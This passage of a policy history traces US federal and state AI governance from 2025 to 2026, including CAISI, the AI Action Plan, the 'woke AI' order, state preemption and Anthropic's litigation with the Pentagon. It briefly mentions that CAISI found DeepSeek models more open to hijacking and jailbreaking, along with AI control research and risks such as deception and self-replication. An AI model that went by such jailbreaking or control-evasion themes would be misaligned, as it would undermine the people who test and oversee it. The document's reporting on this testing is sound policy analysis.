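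In places, Vought's office evidently edited the Biden text line by line. The 2024 definition of AI risks covered "efficacy, safety, equity, fairness, transparency, accountability" and other qualities. The 2025 definition has the same list without "equity". The Biden memorandum counted outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect" as a source of risk, while the new one refers to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic".

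The second change is more important, because software can disadvantage one group without using race or sex directly, for example by relying on postal codes, which often correlate with race. The Biden memorandum required agencies to look for such substitutes and to check whether a system was more accurate for some groups than for others. Later in April, Trump ordered agencies to avoid relying, as far as possible, on disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. That order applied well beyond AI, so Trump would probably have removed the bias tests even if Biden had kept them separate from the safety measures.

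The new list of uses presumed to be high-impact leaves out election systems, industrial pollution, tenant screening, school discipline, emotion detection and child custody. It keeps crime forecasting, bail and parole, immigration risk assessments, medical diagnosis, government benefits and federal hiring. Officials no longer have to presume that the omitted uses are high-impact, but agencies may still have to treat some of them that way because the general definition covers access to education, housing and credit.

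Vought also gave agencies an extra 16 months to apply the safeguards. Systems that should have met Biden's standards by December 2024 could run without the full set of new ones until April 2026. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, analyzed the procurement rules and found elements in the new memorandum similar to Biden's, but described its approach as more flexible and driven by the agencies.

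The advice on buying AI changed in a similar way. The 2024 memorandum on use had suggested that agencies consider carbon emissions when buying computationally intensive AI, and ask suppliers of generative AI for tests covering discriminatory and unsafe outputs. Vought's version drops both suggestions and tells agencies to buy American AI and avoid depending on a single supplier.

### The May order on biological research

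On 5 May 2025, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. He blamed the Biden administration for weak oversight of gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous or easier to spread. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and paused such funding in the United States until the White House had written a new policy.

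Another section gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 90 days to revise or replace the DNA screening framework that the Biden order had commissioned, so that suppliers' screening would be comprehensive and verifiable. Agencies had to write the screening requirement into their research grants. A violation could make an institution ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years, a much clearer penalty than any in Biden's framework.

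Republicans had their own reasons to support measures on dangerous pathogens. Many believed that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, and objected that American research money had gone there. So they did not see biosecurity as a Democratic cause, even though this framework came from Biden's AI order.

In the short run, however, the May order may have weakened screening. The framework's conditions for grant recipients were only just due to start when Trump ordered a revision, so researchers and DNA suppliers could not be sure which version they would have to follow. No new framework had been issued by the 3 August deadline.

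### From AISI to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security" and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although AISI had never issued a binding one. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, noted that Lutnick also contradicted himself by promising in the same statement that commercial AI would remain secure "to our national security standards".

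CAISI's tasks were much closer to AISI's work than Lutnick implied. CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also had to assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and help oppose other countries' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

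The list omits bias, which is consistent with separating security from equity. It also omits loss of human control, although the Biden order had included deception and self-replication among the dangers of advanced models. The words "such as" allow other subjects, but "demonstrable" favors risks that testers can already measure. CAISI's public mandate was therefore narrower than the full range of catastrophic risks.

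Observers disagreed about whether AISI had survived. Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) described Trump as closing the institute and quoted Lutnick calling the new center "a place where people voluntarily go" for analysis and standards. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported the view of Americans for Responsible Innovation that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name because industry and lawmakers of both parties supported it.

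Events over the next months mostly support the second view. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which it fixed within one business day. CAISI also kept working with its British counterpart and an international network of similar bodies, according to NIST's news list. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes joint work with the national laboratories on chemical and biological risks, which used classified data and built on a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments.

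The best-known product of CAISI's first year was an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that the DeepSeek models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and to jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards), and that they repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times more often.

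The DeepSeek study tested both security and political content. AISI's staff had the technical skills for both, and the Trump administration used those skills in its rivalry with China. This probably helped CAISI survive, but it also meant that the center spent some of its limited time on models behind the frontier.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that CAISI still had no law establishing it and that the Commerce Department decided its responsibilities. The article also implies that CAISI had less money than AISI. Even so, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by spring 2026, some of them of unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers sometimes gave it versions with weaker safeguards so testers could see what the models could do.

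### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan*, which Trump had requested in January, on 23 July. It was written by David Sacks, Michael Kratsios, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They justified the revocation by writing that the Biden order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This complaint was more careful than the January fact sheet's because it concerned what the order might have led to.

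The plan's section on frontier models warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It recommended that CAISI test these systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and that federal agencies recruit leading AI researchers and keep their tests up to date. It said that because American models were ahead, their dangers were probably a preview of what foreign adversaries would have later.

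On biosecurity, the plan went further than the Biden order in one respect. It recommended that every institution with federal research funding use DNA suppliers that screened both sequences and customers, and it called for enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation". It also proposed a way for suppliers to share data, since a customer refused by one company could otherwise try another or split a suspicious order among several.

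The section on interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs, acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems were "poorly understood". It proposed a program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to study interpretability, robustness against attack and AI control (keeping AI systems within limits that people set). It justified this research on military grounds, since commanders cannot rely on a system whose behavior they cannot predict. The research is also relevant to loss of human control, a danger missing from CAISI's list of tasks.

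The plan's section on free speech directed NIST to remove all mentions of misinformation, climate change and DEI from its risk framework. CSET pointed out that the framework did not specifically mention misinformation. The framework did call for organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and to document the environmental impact of their models. NIST's 2024 companion document on generative AI, which the Biden order had commissioned, did discuss misinformation. The plan may have been referring to both documents. NIST had not published a revised framework by the end of 2025.

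One could argue from the plan that Republicans had accepted the security half of Biden's policy and rejected the equity half. The passages on weapons and biosecurity would have fitted easily into section 4 of the Biden order, while the NIST instruction directly targeted the vocabulary of section 7. Republicans could remove references to diversity without giving up tests for biological weapons.

Yet the plan combined security with many other subjects, including power plants, manufacturing, schools, deepfakes in court, exports and the labor market. CSET wrote that it "casts a wide net". The plan told CAISI to test models for weapons risks and to check Chinese models for Communist Party "talking points and censorship". The Trump administration had thus produced its own broad AI document, which combined safety measures with different political causes from those in the Biden order.

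Some of the less controversial parts of Biden's policy survived too. The plan supported shared computing for researchers, which the Biden order had started as a pilot, and made the council of agencies' chief AI officers the main forum for coordinating government AI. For workers, it proposed retraining, tax-free employer support for AI courses, a research center on AI and the labor market, and more data on job losses. It did not repeat Biden's concern about workplace surveillance. CSET found that the plan did not address immigration, although many companies and groups, including Google, had stressed it when the White House asked for comments. In September, Trump departed from Biden's approach to immigration by imposing a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers.

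The plan was also only a set of recommendations. Trump signed three orders the same day to carry out parts of it, on data center permits, AI exports and "woke AI". None required the frontier model tests or enforced the DNA screening that the plan recommended.

### What the "woke AI" order requires of suppliers

Trump's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* set rules for federal purchases of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He cited an AI model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, apparently a reference to Google's Gemini, and called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI". The Biden administration had also used the language of catastrophe about bias when Harris, in 2023, used "existential" for the harm that biased software could do to one person.

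Agencies may buy only models whose developers have followed two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

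New contracts must include these principles. If a supplier breaks them and does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the model. Agencies must also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

Suppliers can meet part of the neutrality rule by showing an agency the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to it), or its specifications and test results. The order directs the budget office to avoid demanding model weights where practicable and to allow for technical limits. These provisions make the rule easier to follow, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is neutral. Agency officials could disagree about whether an answer on racism or immigration is accurate or ideological.

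The budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks late, and agencies had until March 2026 to adopt procedures. At a minimum, agencies had to ask suppliers for documents about the model and its acceptable uses, and for a way to report outputs that violated the principles.

Trump wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" private AI models, and the order applies only to companies that want federal business. But it could also affect the wider market, because a company may not want to maintain a separate version of its model for the government. Civil rights groups had hoped to use federal purchasing this way in 2023, and Trump used it for the opposite purpose.

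The "woke AI" order is also in tension with Republicans' complaint in 2024 that officials might use developers' test results to influence what models said. Under the order, officials review test results and other documents about a model's political content, although a company can avoid this by not selling to the government.

When Trump signed the order against "woke AI", he said that the American people did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* reports that he also accused Biden of establishing "toxic diversity, equity, and inclusion ideology", which he said meant the end of AI development. These remarks are some of the clearest evidence that equity language mattered to Trump himself. But he made them while promoting the new order,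 six months after he revoked Biden's in January, so they may not reveal his main reason for the revocation.

### Each strand at the end of 2025

| Strand | Under Biden | By December 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | One survey of developers, with a rule for regular reports proposed | No final rule and no new survey made public | Dropped |
| Voluntary testing | AISI agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Testing continued under CAISI, with a shorter list of named risks | Kept and renamed |
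| Biosecurity | DNA screening as a condition of federal research grants | Stronger penalties ordered, but the new framework was overdue | Kept in principle, delayed in practice |
| Agency safeguards | Minimum practices due by December 2024 | Most practices retained, with more exceptions and a deadline of April 2026 | Renamed and weakened |
| Civil rights | Bias tests for government AI, guidance on housing, hiring and benefits | No general bias tests, and agencies told to avoid disparate-impact enforcement | Mostly dropped, though existing statutes still applied |
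| Workers | Studies of job losses, advice on surveillance and pay | Studies, retraining and AI skills | Partly kept, with less attention to employers' conduct |
| Immigration | Easier visas for AI experts | Absent from the action plan, with a new H-1B fee | Dropped and partly reversed |

The administration treated security and equity differently, which explains several of these results. CAISI kept testing for cyber and biological risks, and Trump supported DNA screening, while his officials removed equity language from the rules on government AI and ordered its removal from the NIST framework.

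Opposition to civil rights measures and to burdens on AI companies explains the treatment of the agency safeguards less well. Vought kept impact assessments, independent review and human appeals, even though they had grown out of the AI Bill of Rights. These safeguards had support in law and in Trump's 2020 order, and they also helped agencies avoid buying software that did not work. Nor does this opposition explain the treatment of visas for AI researchers, which were neither a civil rights measure nor a burden on AI companies but conflicted with Trump's immigration policy.

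Compulsory reporting was the most important exception. It dealt almost entirely with security, so an administration that wanted only to remove Biden's social agenda could have kept the requirement and finished the rule. The action plan instead recommended testing in partnership with companies and did not mention requiring them to report.

The plan proposed using another part of the Defense Production Act to fund manufacturing, so the act itself was not an obstacle. The administration was willing to bind federal agencies, grant recipients and government suppliers, but it avoided placing a new regulatory duty on American AI developers. This distinction explains why the reporting requirement was lost better than any objection to equity does, although no official publicly explained why the Commerce Department had let the proposal lapse.

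Voluntary testing could not fully replace the reports. In 2025, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly announced testing agreements, so xAI could train and release Grok 3 and Grok 4 without one. Even a company with an agreement did not have to supply the other information the Biden order had required, such as its plans for future training runs. The action plan recommended that intelligence agencies collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, but it proposed no regular way for the government to learn about American ones.

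## May 2025 to autumn 2026: party conflict over state AI laws and over Anthropic

While the Trump administration was letting the federal reporting duty lapse, state legislatures kept passing AI laws. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports one such law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Many covered narrow subjects, such as fake sexual images. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 against algorithmic discrimination in hiring, housing and lending. In September 2025 California required the largest developers of frontier models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The two agendas that Biden had combined were thus mostly in separate state laws. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, threatened both agendas.

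### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. It included a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would burden startups and slow the United States in its race with China, but the bill had no federal standard to replace the state laws. Trump's advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the moratorium, and it was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

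Republicans were using a budget procedure that let them pass the bill with a simple majority, but only if its provisions concerned spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband money, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes.

Several Republicans objected to the clause, for different reasons. Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and privacy. Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to copy people's likenesses. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul joined her in a letter to John Thune, the Senate majority leader. According to *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws*, the clause divided the Republicans who usually opposed large technology companies and federal overreach. Representative Marjorie Taylor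 Greene said she had not known about the clause when she voted for the bill and threatened to vote against the final version if the Senate kept it, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025). Opponents outside Congress included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

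Blackburn and Cruz then agreed on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. Blackburn abandoned it within a day or so and sponsored an amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Susan Collins to remove the moratorium. The Senate approved the amendment at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The vote was 99 to 1, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it. The margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption, because Cruz voted for the amendment once his side had lost.

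Catastrophic risk had little to do with this defeat. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. The moratorium was a bundle too, and its breadth helped defeat it, so bundling can hurt deregulation as well as regulation. A senator who wanted to stop Colorado's discrimination law also had to vote against Tennessee's protection for musicians and child safety laws across the country.

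### A Republican bill on testing frontier models

On 29 September 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have required the Energy Department to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold used in the Biden order. Developers would have had to take part and supply the information the department asked for. A company that released a model without complying would have faced a fine of at least $1 million a day.

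The tests were to cover loss of human control, use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure. The bill had no rules on discrimination, although its list of possible harms also included damage to civil liberties, competition and the labor market. The department would have had to propose a permanent oversight system, and the program would have ended after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

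Hawley's bill was much stricter than the Biden order because it would have barred developers from releasing a model without taking part in testing. Hawley had also opposed the moratorium, so he defended state regulation and proposed federal regulation in the same year. His example shows that a conservative could support compulsory testing once it was separate from Biden and from equity provisions, but not that many would. The Senate did not vote on the bill in 2025, though most bills fail for reasons that have little to do with their content.

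### The defense bill and order 14365

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump supported the idea and complained that some states were trying to put DEI ideology into AI models. Republican governors again objected, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. In early December, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defense bill would not include preemption.

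Trump signed order 14365 on 11 December. He argued that different state rules made compliance harder, that some states were forcing companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws reached beyond state borders. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave several agencies a part in opposing state laws:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
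- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to make states with such laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider similar conditions for their own discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
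- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

White House advisers also had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws. Their draft could not override state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centers or state governments' own use of AI. These exemptions limited only the proposed legislation, though many people took them to apply to the whole order. The order did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. It did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk from the proposed legislation, but it allowed advisers to add other topics to the exemptions.

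The only state law Trump named in the order was Colorado's, which he said might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. A draft leaked in November had also criticized California's law on catastrophic risk. The final text omitted that criticism, which made the order look more like an attack on equity rules than on safety rules. But the order also told the commerce secretary to look for laws that might unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information, which could have included California's.

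The America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, wanted federal rules to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Some of Trump's allies were therefore prepared to accept disclosure rules but not rules against algorithmic discrimination.

The order had limited effect because it could not override state laws by itself. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, and the White House published its recommendations to Congress in March, but Congress had not passed a preemption law by the autumn. The order also did not stop states from legislating, and New York's governor signed a law on frontier model safety later in December 2025.

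### Sacks's accusations and Anthropic's Biden officials

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had opposed the moratorium and supported the California law. On 14 October 2025, Sacks replied to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

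Cruz had made the same argument against AISI, but Sacks directed it at one company. The argument fits some state laws better than others. The main duties in California's law applied only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so few startups had reason to fear it. Sacks also made the more partisan claim that Anthropic was trying to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states.

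Clark called the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas, as quoted in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation and compared his views to Vice President Vance's. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended the company. Hoffman was a major Democratic donor, so his support may have strengthened the impression that Anthropic was aligned with the Democrats.

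Sacks and conservative media also drew attention to the company's hiring of former Biden officials. Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of AISI, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, became an outside adviser to the company. Fox News ran a headline describing Anthropic's "Democratic ties" as "under fire".

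Experience may explain much of this hiring. The government had started testing frontier models under Biden, so most people who had done that work had worked for him. Anthropic also recruited Republicans. In February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. Still, some of the people most closely associated with the Biden order now had ties to Anthropic, which made it easy to treat the company as a continuation of the order.

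### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's most serious conflict with the administration began as a contract dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn officials told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

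According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of military systems. Hegseth might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Republicans had objected when Biden used the same act only to collect information.

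The two sides disagreed about Anthropic's control over Claude as well as about the restrictions themselves:

| Subject | The Pentagon's position | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Military decisions | No supplier should have a veto over lawful operations | The military makes the decisions, but some uses are beyond what AI can do safely |
| The two restrictions | The law, not a company's terms of service, should set the limits | Claude is too unreliable for autonomous killing, and surveillance law was not written with AI in mind |
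| Exceptions | Officials would have had to call the company in real time for permission, which amounted to an approval role | The company was offering flexibility and did not want a role in operations |
| Control of the model | Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards or weights, or disable it during a war | Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the military has it, and the Pentagon tests each new version |
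| Past conduct | An executive questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which raised doubts about its reliability | The episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told officials he had no objection |

Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

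Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, calling the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. He announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

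Neither of Anthropic's restrictions concerned race, sex or diversity, so "woke" was a strange word for them. The Biden order had not covered military AI either. The Pentagon's underlying complaint was not obviously partisan, since officials of either party might object to a supplier that kept the right to forbid lawful uses of its product. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute raised this objection without mentioning left-wing politics. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that officials have to worry about a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

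### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. One, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, a 2018 procurement law, refers more broadly to "any person" who might manipulate a product.

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation under section 3252. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. Her main evidence came from the government. Emil Michael had written in a Pentagon memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance while the same restrictions were in force. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote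 to Amodei about a possible contract that "we are very close here". Officials later discussed how to use the company's new Mythos model. Lin concluded that they could not really have feared sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had been less sympathetic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. In its order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court traced the decision to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the military's need for AI during a war.

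On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the Pentagon did not need to prove bad intentions. He accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and that the military cannot keep using an old one forever. He also rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it wanted more regulation of AI.

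Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was about deception and subversion, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts can both be right about the statutes, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. Their accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin relied on the public attacks and how broad the punishment was, while Katsas relied on timing, since Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years but lost its military business only when it rejected the contract term. The contract dispute probably explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but it explains less well why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated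 to the military.

Hegseth celebrated the appeals ruling on X, and Anthropic pointed out that another court had found the parallel designation unlawful (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

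The judges' votes partly followed party lines. Biden had appointed Lin, and Trump had appointed Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao. But George H. W. Bush had appointed Henderson. Anthropic's supporters in court were politically mixed. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, among them.

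### The campaign against "doomerism"

In September 2026 Trump's allies turned their criticism to Amodei himself. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that a memo by a political adviser to Trump was circulating in the White House. The memo described Amodei as one of the builders of effective altruism, and claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying these to Amodei directly. One person close to the administration said Amodei stood for a "globalist approach to innovation" at odds with Trump's agenda.

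Amodei denies belonging to the movement. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told an interviewer in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. But the family connection in the memo is real, as Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to lead Open Philanthropy, which had funded RAND.

The same month, Sacks called the alarm about AI a political ploy and suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had drawn new attention to AI regulation, was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

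Trump had revoked the Biden order 20 months earlier, so its contents can hardly have mattered much to these attacks. But people who had worked on it were still active, as were the donors and researchers whom conservatives had linked to it. With the federal reporting duty gone, companies that wanted binding rules had to turn to the states. California and New York, both run by Democrats, adopted the main ones, so supporting those rules could look like supporting the Democratic Party. Investors and rival companies that opposed the rules had a commercial reason to encourage that impression. A reader of the memo could conclude that Amodei was an opponent without knowing anything about the 10^26 threshold.

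Amodei's own conduct also contributed. In an internal message that leaked in March, he told employees that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for favoring regulation. Critics could quote the message, although it became public only after the formal designation. Curi (2026) reported in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* that a brief prepared for Trump in September accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and "deep Democratic ties".

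The memo singled out Amodei, although Curi and Caputo noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had also called for slower development that month. Their sources said that Trump's surrogates found Amodei an easy target because of his politics as well as his focus on safety. Some Democrats, including a donor who had invested in an AI company, also criticized effective altruism.

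Trump had a private dinner with Amodei on 27 September despite the label and his rejection of the safeguards Amodei wanted, according to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

### Campaign money on both sides

Meanwhile, companies and investors were spending heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants light national rules in place of state ones, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Meta put a reported $65 million into its own committees, mostly for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and hoped to raise at least $50 million.

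This contest cut across party lines. Leading the Future has separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had sponsored his state's frontier model law. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the network behind Public First Action. One of the first candidates that group advertised for was Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee.

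## April to August 2026: the Trump administration adopts pre-release review

In April 2026, a month after the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The Trump administration had avoided placing new duties on American AI developers, but it now began looking for a way to test or inspect such models before their developers released them. By August it had a procedure for this pre-release review, had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and had persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch.

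### Claude Mythos Preview and the abandoned May order

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could detect very complicated vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them, which shortens the time hackers need to prepare an attack. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws. The company released it only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing.

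A model that can find software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, since its users can either repair the flaws or use them to break in. If banks, utilities and software companies get the model a few weeks before everyone else, they can fix many of their flaws before attackers find them. This is a good reason to delay general release, but it does not show whether the developer or the government should choose who gets the model first.

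Anthropic could not contain the problem by withholding its own model. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities and Chinese developers were racing to catch up, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House was considering an executive order on new models and writing guidance to let agencies bypass the Pentagon's label and use Anthropic's latest systems, which Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) described as "too powerful to ignore".

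Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing hours before. He was concerned that the order would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Trump reportedly changed his mind after David Sacks, who was no longer his AI adviser, raised concerns. The draft had asked developers to give the government access up to 90 days before release. Trump signed a version with a 30-day window in private on 2 June.

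Trump and his officials did not describe this as a change of mind. In the order's opening section, Trump took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI developers, then wrote that advanced AI also brought "new national security considerations". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasted Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's cooperation with industry. Neither document mentions that the Biden order had required developers to report tests of this same ability.

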